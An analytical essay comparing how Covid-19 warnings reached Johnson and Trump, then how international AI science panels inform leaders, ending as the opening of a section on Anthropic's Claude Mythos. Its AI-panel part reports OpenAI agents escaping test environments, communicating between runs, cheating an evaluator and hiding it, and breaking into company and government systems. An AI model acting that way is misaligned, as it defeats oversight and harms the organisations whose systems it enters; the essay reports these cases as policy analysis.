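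The government's chief scientific adviser can call a precautionary meeting of SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, but formal activation comes from COBR, the ministers' crisis meeting, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 1 Public Hearing on 22 June 2023* (2023) records the Inquiry's lawyer describing COBR as a briefing system, a unit, a room and a secretariat. The minister whose department leads on the emergency normally takes the chair, so the health secretary usually chairs the first meetings on a new disease, without the prime minister.

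Subgroups report their findings to SAGE, and Vallance and Whitty take them from SAGE to COBR. The findings reach the prime minister through the health secretary, a private secretary's note or a personal briefing by the two advisers. The other scientists on SAGE do not normally brief him.

### What Johnson heard in January and February

Vallance learned of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan from news reports and put his SAGE staff on watch on 3 January. Ten days later, when no case had yet reached the country, NERVTAG rated the risk to the British population "very low". According to Vallance's witness statement (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023), such ratings describe only the danger on the day. A minister who did not know this could easily mistake the rating for a forecast.

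SAGE first met on 22 January. Its members had evidence that the virus passed between people but did not know whether it could keep spreading that way. By the end of a two-day WHO meeting that started the same day, experts had confirmed human-to-human transmission and estimated that each infected person gave the virus to between 1.4 and 2.5 others on average.

On 28 January SAGE judged that the virus spread more easily than SARS, a related disease that had caused a smaller epidemic in 2003, and advised the government to base its worst case on a flu pandemic without a vaccine. Its members learned that British laboratories would soon be able to run 400 to 500 tests a day, which Vallance thought would not be enough to contain a major outbreak. The same day Whitty emailed Johnson's health adviser, Will Warr, with two scenarios for planners, one in which China mostly contained the virus and another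 in which a major pandemic killed many people in Britain. Whitty wrote that "over-calling" the danger could have a substantial economic cost, but that "under-calling" it would do even more harm through deaths and social damage.

Johnson's Cabinet met in Sunderland on 31 January. In his brief, officials advised him to start preparing for "the reasonable worst case" and reported Whitty's view that its likelihood was about 10 percent. In British planning, this term means the worst that could realistically happen without countermeasures. The passages Johnson quotes from the brief give this probability but no number of deaths. The Independent reported that Hancock later told MPs that in late January COBR had already approved a planning figure of 820,000 deaths, which his department had worked out from the 1918 flu pandemic.

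A 10 percent chance of 820,000 deaths is an expected loss of 82,000 lives. Nothing in Johnson's account suggests that anyone combined the two numbers for him. His brief gave the odds without describing how serious the consequences could be, whereas Southwood's working party had described the possible consequences of mad cow disease in 1989 without giving the odds. Hancock told the Cabinet that the new virus killed about 2 percent of patients, a lower rate than SARS. Johnson took some comfort from this and, according to the minutes, summed up by saying that people should not panic.

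Accounts of what Johnson heard next conflict. Whitty's witness statement, also published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), records a meeting with Johnson on 4 February. Whitty testified that scientists had warned Johnson early that month of 100,000 to 300,000 deaths, according to the ITV News report *'UK was woefully unprepared'* (Denison, 2023). Johnson's account of 4 February mentions only an update on the evacuation of British citizens from China.

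On 5 February officials told COBR that China might still contain the virus. The next day Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, messaged aides that Vallance thought it was "probably out of control now and will sweep the world", a much starker assessment than ministers had just heard.

Vallance was worried enough on 7 February to ask Cummings privately whether Johnson understood how dangerous the virus was. Cummings said Johnson did not. The health department had raised the subject during a visit by Johnson, and its officials thought he had not been very interested. Cummings arranged a meeting for the next working day, Monday 10 February, which was the first time Vallance spoke to Johnson about the outbreak. Whitty explained the scenarios from his email. Vallance thought Johnson left expecting the virus to be contained, though Cummings and the other aides had understood. Vallance knew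 of no official record of the meeting, and he and Johnson remember different people in the room.

Whitty gave the whole Cabinet a fuller warning on 14 February. He said that nobody would be immune, there was no vaccine, and up to half the population would fall ill if the virus did not die out with the seasons. Half the British population is about 33 million people, and at Hancock's earlier figure of 2 percent, about 670,000 of them would die. But Whitty also said that all the patients in Britain so far had mild or moderate symptoms and should recover fully. Johnson remembers that remark as "a crumb of comfort".

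Parliament then went into recess. Johnson received no information about the virus from his staff between 14 and 24 February, according to openDemocracy's *Boris Johnson took no Covid updates during February 2020 half-term break*. The Independent's *Record show Boris Johnson took break in crucial period before Covid pandemic* reported that, contrary to his testimony, official records show he took four days off in that period. Johnson maintains that his private secretaries kept him informed at all stages.

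During the recess SAGE learned that the public health agency could trace the contacts of only five new cases a week. There were nine confirmed cases in the country at the time, and later analysis put the true number at 33 or more. When the Cabinet met on 25 February, the virus was not officially on the agenda. Johnson closed the discussion by saying the fall in new cases in China was encouraging.

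Hancock had chaired COBR on the virus at least five times by about 27 February, when Johnson asked to take the chair himself. Johnson's private secretary suggested that he do so once, to "signal your active involvement", and then hand back to Hancock. On 28 February, the day news came of the first British death, Whitty explained lockdowns and their downsides to Johnson in the Cabinet Room. That night Johnson read a note from Katharine Hammond, who ran COBR's secretariat. She wrote that in the reasonable worst case 80 percent of the population would catch the virus and up to 1 percent of those infected would die, a toll of up to 520,000.

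Hammond also wrote that this worst case resembled a severe flu pandemic. Johnson remembers wondering, "Half a million deaths or a bad flu epidemic?", and nobody on his team seemed sure. The two descriptions were consistent, because planners use "severe pandemic flu" to mean a catastrophe on the scale of 1918, whereas most people think of a bad winter. COBR had approved the larger figure a month earlier, but the planners' wording still obscured the danger for the prime minister.

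Some officials understood the same advisers at once. Sir Andrew Parker, the head of the security service MI5, heard a warning from Vallance and Whitty in early February and activated his agency's pandemic plan "pretty much that day". He said, "I'm inclined to listen to scientists."

### From the first plan to lockdown

Johnson chaired COBR on the virus for the first time on 2 March. The next day he published an action plan with stages for containing the virus, delaying it and limiting the damage, and told the public that the country was "extremely well prepared". Hancock told Cabinet that day that apart from the plan it was "business as usual".

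The scientists were not yet recommending drastic measures. On 9 March, Whitty advised COBR that full household isolation was not needed immediately and that officials should, within the next ten days, tell people with mild symptoms to stay at home. He argued in public that if the government imposed restrictions too early, people would tire of them before the peak. The aim was to flatten the epidemic rather than stop it. Vallance later said, according to the BBC, that the scientists had been "wrong" to think they could adjust restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave.

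On 10 March Johnson was disturbed to read that 8 percent of diagnosed patients in Lombardy had died. By 13 March it was clear that Britain had several times more cases than anyone had estimated. On 16 March he asked everyone to avoid unnecessary contact and whole households to isolate if one member had symptoms. He imposed a lockdown on 23 March.

### What the Inquiry found about the advice

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, reported on these decisions on 20 November 2025. In her statement on publication, *Module 2 Report*, Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month". The inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* blames a lack of urgency in all four UK governments, poor testing, "misleading assurances" from the health department, and a widespread belief that the country was well prepared. As the lead department, the health department was therefore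 reporting on its own readiness, as the agriculture ministry had reported on its own controls during the mad cow crisis.

Hallett (2025) judged in the full report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, that SAGE gave high-quality advice under great pressure. Her main criticisms were of the questions SAGE was asked and the form of its answers.

COBR's secretariat sent SAGE most of its questions in the early months. Some were so broad that scientists had to ask what officials meant, while others called for more detail than the evidence could support. Ministers did not tell SAGE what they wanted to achieve. On 20 February its members asked what the government was trying to do about the epidemic, because the scientific questions depended on the answer. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, testified that SPI-M was slow to study lockdown in detail because he did not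 know whether such radical measures were "politically acceptable". Vallance, however, states that Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London and others modelled various degrees of lockdown comprehensively in early February. Perhaps both are right, and the models existed but few people considered lockdown a realistic option.

SAGE's minutes gave a single agreed view, a practice that came from a review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, whose author wanted ministers to have one rounded statement of the science. Hallett found that the minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally stated how confident the group was. Under the rules introduced after mad cow disease, scientific committees were supposed to report both. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist who sat on SPI-M's emergency group, argued that a single view gives ministers too few options and steers policy "along a particular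 route". Whitty agreed that SAGE should have graded its confidence from the start.

Vallance and Whitty conveyed the range of opinion when they spoke to Johnson, but this helped only the people in the room. A submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) defends the system on the ground that consensus in SAGE never required anyone to suppress dissent. Jonathan Van-Tam, Whitty's deputy, made the best argument for consensus when he said that a prime minister faced with several opinions would simply ask Vallance and Whitty which one to believe, and would end up relying on one person's view. One modeller estimated that the consensus approach caused a delay of two days at most. Hallett concluded that the approach had worked on balance, and recommended stating confidence levels and the reasons for uncertainty, and giving ministers a range of options.

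A less obvious problem with having only two messengers was that few people could check whether the message had been distorted. Scientists on SAGE rarely learned how Vallance and Whitty had used their work, which one scientist said seemed to vanish "into a black hole". They had no way to find out if Johnson had misunderstood their advice.

Johnson often did misunderstand. Vallance wrote in his diary in May 2020, after a meeting on schools, that Johnson was "clearly bamboozled", and in July that he "just couldn't get" doubling times. Vallance thought Johnson was not unusual among ministers in finding such concepts hard. Doubling times show how much a delay increases infections. On 11 February SAGE had a paper estimating that cases doubled every three to five days. At that rate, a week's delay multiplies infections by between 2.6 and 5, and a month's delay by more than 60.

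Hallett also found that the scientists were cautious. According to the BBC's summary, containment had failed by 12 March, but experts did not advise abandoning it because they did not know how far the virus had spread. Whitty did not want the UK to be the first country to give it up. Johnson had repeatedly said that he was following the science, and some of the scientific advice in those weeks was to wait.

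### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

Hallett's best-known finding is that lockdown should have started a week earlier, on 16 March. Citing modelling, she said this would have cut deaths in England in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by 48 percent (RNZ, 2025), or about 23,000 people. She also said lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the government had introduced the milder restrictions sooner.

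The figure matches a study that researchers at Imperial College London published in 2021. They estimated that locking down a week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with a range of 15,900 to 38,400 for the second number. An earlier lockdown could therefore have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives.

In a 2021 paper in *Biometrics*, the Edinburgh statistician Simon Wood worked backwards from dates of death and concluded that fatal infections had probably started falling before the lockdown of 23 March. If so, voluntary caution and the advice of 16 March were already working, and the legal order added less than the Imperial model suggests. This would weaken the 23,000 estimate but support Hallett's other claim, that earlier advice might have made lockdown unnecessary. Vallance makes the general point that a model's results depend on its assumptions. The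 estimate also stops on 1 July, so it leaves out any later effects, such as more people remaining vulnerable to the second wave. Johnson still thinks the first lockdown was essential, but he calls recent research on lockdowns "oddly vague and contradictory".

The estimate of 23,000 deaths covers only a one-week delay in March. By 13 March Vallance and his colleagues knew they had badly undercounted cases, so a lockdown on 16 March would have required ministers to act three days after that discovery. Nobody has a comparable estimate for the weeks in February when Johnson was not paying attention, though building up testing and contact tracing then could have changed the choices he faced.

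Hallett made 19 recommendations, including central taskforces to run the response to a long emergency (Dunton, *Covid Inquiry*, 2025). According to its website, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry wants COBR to remain the first structure used in a crisis, with a plan agreed in advance for replacing it if the emergency drags on. For SAGE, Hallett proposed a public register of experts, open to applications, because in January 2020 Vallance and Whitty had picked scientists they already knew of. She also wanted Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland represented from the first meeting.

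The government replied to the inquiry on 25 March 2026, and its foreword called the pandemic the greatest challenge to the system of government in a generation (UK Government, 2026). The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026) lists a failure to turn scientific advice into coherent policy. A minister told Parliament the same day that the chief scientific advisers of the three devolved governments would now be invited to SAGE from the outset, and that the government would publish its progress on the recommendations (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 25th March 2026*, 2026). These changes are sensible, but most concern who attends meetings, and none would ensure that a prime minister who had heard a warning had understood it.

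### What Trump heard

Washington had no equivalent of SAGE and no fixed route for scientific warnings to reach the president. The government's disease experts worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the health department. In 2018, White House officials had merged the pandemic directorate, opened in 2015, into a larger office. Trump received warnings from his health secretary, intelligence briefers, national security staff and a trade adviser, but none of them had the job of reconciling the warnings.

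The CDC's director, Robert Redfield, heard about the outbreak from his Chinese counterpart on 3 January, the same day Vallance put his staff on watch. Alex Azar, the health secretary, called Trump about it on 18 January. According to the Washington Post, Trump interrupted to ask when flavoured vaping products would return to the market. On 22 January, after the first American case, Trump told CNBC, "We have it totally under control."

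The virus appeared in Trump's intelligence briefings from late January. The Washington Post reported in April 2020 that more than a dozen classified briefings in January and February had covered it, including the prospect of severe political and economic consequences. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence disputed details of the report. Trump said that his briefers first raised the virus late in January and spoke of it in a "very non-threatening" manner. Both accounts could be true, since the briefers may have mentioned the virus repeatedly without making it sound urgent.

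The journalist Bob Woodward recounts in *Rage* (2020) that Robert O'Brien, the national security adviser, told Trump on 28 January that the virus would be "the biggest national security threat you face in your presidency". O'Brien's deputy, Matthew Pottinger, agreed. Pottinger had reported from China during the SARS outbreak and had been telephoning doctors there, one of whom told him to think of the 1918 flu, not SARS. In Britain, COBR had received the 1918 comparison as a planning figure, while in Washington the president heard it directly and in plain language. Trump later told Woodward that he did not remember O'Brien's remark.

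Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, warned colleagues in a memo on 29 January that a pandemic could kill more than half a million Americans. On 23 February he addressed a second memo to the president, raising the possible toll to between one and two million. His figures were close to those epidemiologists would soon produce. But Navarro was an economist known for his hostility to China, and his first memo argued for a ban on travel from there, which he might have favoured anyway. Trump said in April that he had not seen the memos.

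The president's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) played little part. When the White House named a coronavirus task force on 29 January, its 12 members did not include Kelvin Droegemeier, the OSTP director. On 3 February the office asked the National Academies what data would help to establish the origin of the virus. In March it helped organise a database of research papers for scientists to search with AI, and a group of companies and laboratories that gave researchers access to supercomputers. This work was useful, but none of it involved warning the president. In London, Johnson's science adviser had been able to get a meeting with him in one working day.

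### What Trump said in February

On 31 January, three days after O'Brien's warning, the Trump administration declared a public health emergency and barred most foreigners who had recently been in China. SAGE judged on 3 February that even if Britain stopped 95 percent of infected arrivals, it might gain only about an extra month. A month would have helped if either government had used it to build up testing, but the test kits the CDC sent to American laboratories in early February were faulty.

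On 7 February Trump told Woodward, in a phone call recorded with his permission, that the virus travelled through the air and was deadlier than even a severe flu, with a death rate of about 5 percent. "This is deadly stuff," he said. He had spoken to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the night before, so his information may have come from Xi as well as his own staff. His figure was higher than the 1 to 3 percent in SAGE's paper four days later.

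Three days after the call, Trump told a rally in New Hampshire that the virus might disappear by April, when the weather got warmer. On 25 February Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC scientist, warned reporters that the virus would spread in American communities and that families should prepare for serious disruption. Share prices fell and Trump was furious. The next day he put his vice-president, Mike Pence, in charge of the task force and said that the number of American cases, then 15 by his count, would soon be "down to close to zero". On 27 February Johnson's private secretary reported 15 cases in Britain too. Both counts were low mostly because doctors had tested so few people.

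When Woodward spoke to Trump again on 19 March, Trump said, "I wanted to always play it down," explaining that he did not want to create a panic. Trump's defenders can point out that his experts were not unanimous. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease specialist, said on television on 29 February that Americans did not yet need to change their daily habits, though he added that this could change.

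### Transmission time and response time in the two capitals

The WHO meeting that ended on 23 January is a common starting point because specialists in both countries knew by then that a dangerous virus was spreading between people. Counting from 3 January instead would add 20 days to the time the warning took to reach each head of government.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists knew | 23 January | 23 January |
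| Leader warned | 31 January, in a Cabinet brief | 28 January, by O'Brien |
| Transmission time | 8 days | 5 days |
| First official act that followed | 10 February, powers to detain suspected carriers | 31 January, health emergency and travel limits |
| Response time | 10 days | 3 days |
| Public told to avoid contact | 16 March | 16 March |
| Time from warning to that advice | 45 days | 48 days |

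By the strict definition, the warning moved quickly in both capitals and both governments responded promptly. But their first measures targeted travellers and suspected cases, not the epidemic already spreading undetected at home. The last row better measures how long each country was exposed, and its figures are almost the same for both.

The times look different under Cynthia Grabo's test, that a leader must know he has been warned. Trump met it by 7 February, 15 days after the WHO meeting, when Woodward taped him describing the danger. He asked the public to change its behaviour 38 days later. If Johnson's account is accurate, he did not grasp the scale until 28 February, 36 days after the meeting, and gave his advice to the public 17 days later. That account also suits him, because failing to understand is easier to forgive than understanding and doing nothing. Whitty's evidence about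 early February would mean that much of the delay came in responding to the warning rather than in the warning reaching Johnson.

Washington's failure was therefore fairly clearly one of response. The national security adviser warned the president in person, and a closer adviser or a faster memo could not have improved on that. London's failure was one of both warning and response. Johnson had good advisers with quick access to him, but they first gave him odds without a death toll, then a death toll in terms he misread, and for the first half of March they advised him not to act too soon.

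On 16 March Ferguson's team published estimates that, if nobody did anything, the virus would kill 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Press accounts credited the report with changing policy in both capitals. Yet Hammond had given Johnson almost the same British figure 17 days earlier, and Navarro had put a similar American one in his memo 22 days earlier. The report added a comparison of policies, which showed that the milder measures Britain had planned would still overwhelm its hospitals and might leave about 250,000 people dead. SAGE could probably have given Johnson some version of that comparison sooner if ministers had told it that they aimed to keep the hospitals running.

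## Scientific panels on AI: the International AI Safety Report, the UN and the EU

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Boris Johnson could call Vallance and Whitty, who could in turn call modellers at several universities. Few heads of government have comparable access to expertise on frontier AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body, found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

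International panels try to fill this gap. Scientists from many countries agree on one account of the evidence, and every government receives the same text at little cost. Climate scientists have advised governments this way since 1988 through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). AI now has two such panels, and the European Union has a third that can also warn officials about an individual AI model.

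### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in England for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, chairs it and has final responsibility for the text. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), lists more than 30 writers and a separate advisory panel of nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

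The government nominees gave "technical feedback only", and the writers decided what to do with it. Governments can therefore choose some of the reviewers but do not control the report's conclusions. In the IPCC, by contrast, government delegates approve the summaries line by line, which makes the summaries slower to produce but harder for governments to disown. China nominated a member for the 2026 edition. The United States, whose companies build many of the leading models, is not on the list.

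A country's choice of representative probably affects what it gets from its seat. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim report of May 2024, lists Mona Nemer, Canada's chief science adviser, and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony for Japan. Nemer's job already included advising her government, so she could pass the findings on to it. A company researcher or a professor might not have that access.

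The International AI Safety Report describes rival views when experts disagree. On jobs, for example, some economists expect new work to offset the losses, while others expect automation to cut employment and wages significantly. This is more open than SAGE's minutes, which usually left minority opinions out. But a disclaimer adds that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, or even of the chair. A country's nominee can therefore disagree with a finding without telling anyone, so a prime minister cannot assume that the country's own expert agrees with the whole report.

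The International AI Safety Report contains no policy recommendations. Staff from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and the UK's AI Security Institute run its secretariat. The UK institute therefore helps inform dozens of governments, but it wrote directly to its own prime minister when it wanted to warn him in November 2026.

### How old the evidence is

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) covered evidence up to 5 December 2024 and appeared 55 days later, on 29 January 2025. On 20 December, OpenAI announced test results for a new model called o3. It reported that o3 solved about 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems by professional mathematicians, on which earlier models had solved under 2 percent. The report's main text was thus out of date on mathematical reasoning 15 days after the evidence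 cutoff, and Bengio added a note about o3 to the published version.

Later events partly justify the delay. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, tested the public version and found that it solved about 10 percent of the problems. That was still a large advance, but a panel that had rushed the December figure to heads of government would have overstated the abilities of the model the public could use.

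The 2026 edition came out on 3 February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025, so its newest evidence was at least 65 days old at publication. One of its headline findings is that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. According to the UN panel, one study found that the length of software tasks such systems can manage was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the half hour would have grown to between 37 and 43 minutes by the day of publication, and to roughly 80 to 160 minutes by 21 September 2026, when a group of world leaders issued a joint statement on frontier AI.

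These are extrapolations, but they show that most of the staleness comes from the long wait between editions. The figure was somewhat too low after two months of editing and badly wrong by the time the next edition appeared. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) drew the same conclusion in the first of the shorter "key updates" to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published that October, where they explain that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". That update covered capabilities. Bengio and colleagues published another in November, on safeguards and risk management.

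The updates shortened the wait between reports, but the evidence in the October update was no fresher than in a full edition. For instance, the best score it reported on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in over 100 subjects, was about 26 percent and dated from August, roughly two months earlier.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created its panel in August 2025 and appointed the 40 members, who serve as individuals and not as delegates. Two are from the United States and two from China. The first co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel's mandate is broader than the International AI Safety Report's. It covers the opportunities and social effects of AI as well as its dangers, but excludes military uses. The panel's reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. UN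 staff provide the secretariat but do not approve the findings.

The panel published a preliminary report at the start of July 2026. Its members affirmed a "broad consensus", though none had to endorse every point. Like Bengio's other report, it described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they make large decisions but may get it too late. The members wrote that nobody has a scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that agents had already broken them. At the launch, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026).

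On 21 September the panel issued its first short brief on a single subject, the escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment. The panel's web page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, summarises what happened between May and July. During cybersecurity training and tests, the agents got round network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel relied on disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models.

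The panel published its brief seven to twelve weeks after the incident ended, much sooner than if it had waited for an annual report. It released the brief unedited to reach world leaders while they were in New York. The press had already covered the escape widely, so the panel contributed an interpretation of the event. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the panel accepted that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity, but considered it more serious that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

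Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to this emphasis. They argue that the panel treated a company's failure of oversight as "a technical mystery requiring computational fixes" and neglected ordinary corporate liability. They also question why it chose this incident and criticise its opacity. The first objection is only partly fair, because the panel did mention the basic security failures and reviewed incident reporting and independent scrutiny in other industries. But a head of government who reads that an AI developed its own goals will probably turn to scientists, whereas one who reads that a company neglected basic security will turn to lawyers and inspectors. A panel's emphasis therefore influences the response even when it recommends nothing.

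### The EU's qualified alert

The EU's AI Act of 2024 provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, whom the European Commission selects. They advise the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Article 90 of the Act also lets them send the office a formal warning called a qualified alert.

The panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", a category that carries extra duties for the developer. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add models of equivalent capability. An alert must describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and identify a contact at the developer.

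After informing the AI Board, on which the member states sit, the Commission may demand documents from the company, test the model itself, and if necessary restrict the model or order its withdrawal. An alert is therefore the only product of the three panels that can lead directly to a legal order. But the Commission does not have to use these powers, and Article 90 sets no deadline for a reply.

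No alert appears to have become public by early December 2026. Article 90 does not require anyone to announce one, so the Commission could have received an alert in private. The law makes some warnings difficult. The panel cannot request company records itself and has to ask the Commission to do so. The Act also generally exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, the stage at which engineers are likely to notice a new danger first.

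| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly, 2025 | AI Act, 2024 |
| Who picks the experts | Governments nominate advisers, while a separate team writes | General Assembly appoints 40 | Commission selects up to 60 |
| Product | Yearly report and shorter updates | Yearly report and briefs on single subjects | Advice, and alerts about single models |
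| Main recipients | Governments at AI summits | All UN member states | The Commission's AI Office |

None of these routes leads directly to a head of government. The German chancellor, for example, would hear of an EU panel alert about a model only if somebody in Brussels or Berlin passed it on.

### What reached the leaders

Each edition of the International AI Safety Report came out shortly before a summit. The interim report preceded the Seoul summit of May 2024, and the first full edition preceded the Paris summit of February 2025. The 2026 edition appeared 13 days before India's AI Impact Summit opened in New Delhi on 16 February. Bengio discussed it there in a one-hour session with Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, and Adam Beaumont, the director of the AI Security Institute, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).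 They were a suitable audience, but Teo would still have had to take the findings to her prime minister.

The UN panel's preliminary report went to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Company executives reached heads of government more directly. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes how the G7, the group of large rich democracies, invited the heads of frontier AI companies to sit with its leaders at Évian in France.

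On 21 September 2026, the president of Finland published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which was the clearest sign that leaders had absorbed a warning. Its first signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya and Singapore. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day. The United States, China and the United Kingdom were not on the original list.

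The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents and UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and convene states when AI passes agreed thresholds.

The leaders did not mention any scientific panel or report. They referred to recent cases of AI systems evading test safeguards and breaking into real systems, and to warnings from "leading scientists and executives". Bengio is the most obvious of these scientists, and the UN brief was about those incidents. But the brief appeared on the same day as the statement, which must have taken some time to circulate among 20 governments, so the brief probably did not prompt it. Ten of the 20 countries, including Finland and Norway, whose leaders head the list, had no nominee on the International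 AI Safety Report's advisory panel. Neither panel had recommended any of the measures that the leaders wanted. The reports may have prepared the leaders' officials to take the incidents seriously, but the incidents, and the scientists and executives talking about them, are more likely to have prompted the statement.

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed the leaders' proposals as a first step. The leaders had not mentioned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement, but in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive* he wanted countries to press companies to limit it.

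The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 speeches in that year's UN general debate raised AI, while only five had done so four years earlier. On 23 September Bengio briefed ministers at the Security Council, alongside the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The same day Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, who had signed the leaders' statement, revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics. His own officials probably knew more about that case than any international panel did.

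### Legitimacy, slowness and caution

The best argument for panels is that governments can accept their findings without having to trust a rival's agency or a company. Panels also give countries with no testing institute a competent summary that they could not produce alone. This helps the leaders of Kazakhstan and Moldova, for example, who both signed the September statement.

The UN's legitimacy has not won over the United States, where it would matter most. On 22 September Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected outright any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, made a similar point to the Security Council. Trump was objecting to international control, not to the scientists' findings, but his advisers still have little reason to show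 him a UN document.

A leader who hears the same warning from both global panels is also getting less independent confirmation than it seems, because some of the same people work on both. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and at least two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the report's 2026 edition.

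The criticism that panels are too slow applies most to the annual reports, whose figures can be several times too low before the next edition. The UN brief shows that a panel can publish within weeks when it covers a single event. Even that is too slow for an emergency, and panels depend on companies and testing bodies for their facts, so they are better suited to explaining a danger than to discovering it.

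In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio, stated that "current systems lack the capabilities" to cause a loss of control. In September the UN panel, which he co-chairs, found that the conditions for one had come together that summer. New evidence explains part of the change, but the two reports also defined loss of control differently. The February report defined it as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, while the UN panel's definition covers any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI's agents arguably fit the September definition but not the February one, because people did stop them. The February report had also warned that models were increasingly able to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, which is close to what the agents then did. A prime minister who read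 only the sentence about current systems would have been falsely reassured, much as readers of the Southwood report were by the word "remote".

The UN panel gave no estimate of the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. That is honest, since nobody has good data, but it leaves leaders in roughly the position of British ministers in 1989, when Southwood's group warned them of a grave consequence without giving its odds. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report added forecasts of AI capabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. Similar ranges for the risks would give a head of government more to act on, provided that the scientists also explained how little evidence supported them.

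## Claude Mythos and the White House, February to July 2026

Scientific panels rely on AI companies for many of their facts, but in early 2026 the White House learned about a dangerous model directly from its maker, the San Francisco company Anthropic. The model, Claude Mythos, could find software flaws that human experts had missed for decades and link several of them into a working attack by itself. Anthropic announced it on 7 April but did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave access first to 12 American technology and financial firms, and then to about 40 more companies, so that they could repair their software before hackers had similar tools (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026).

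Anthropic was an awkward messenger. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Trump had told every federal agency to stop using its products. A court had blocked that ban by April, but many officials still distrusted the company.

### What officials knew before the announcement

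Most of the evidence about the early weeks comes from officials who spoke to Politico anonymously. One said that officials knew of Mythos in February, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn*. A first draft of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity was already circulating in the government that month. Between late February and March, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and vice-president JD Vance began receiving confidential briefings on what Mythos could do and what the AI laboratories were developing internally. Startmag's *How and Why the White House Is Divided on AI*, which summarises Politico's reconstruction, does not name the people who briefed them.

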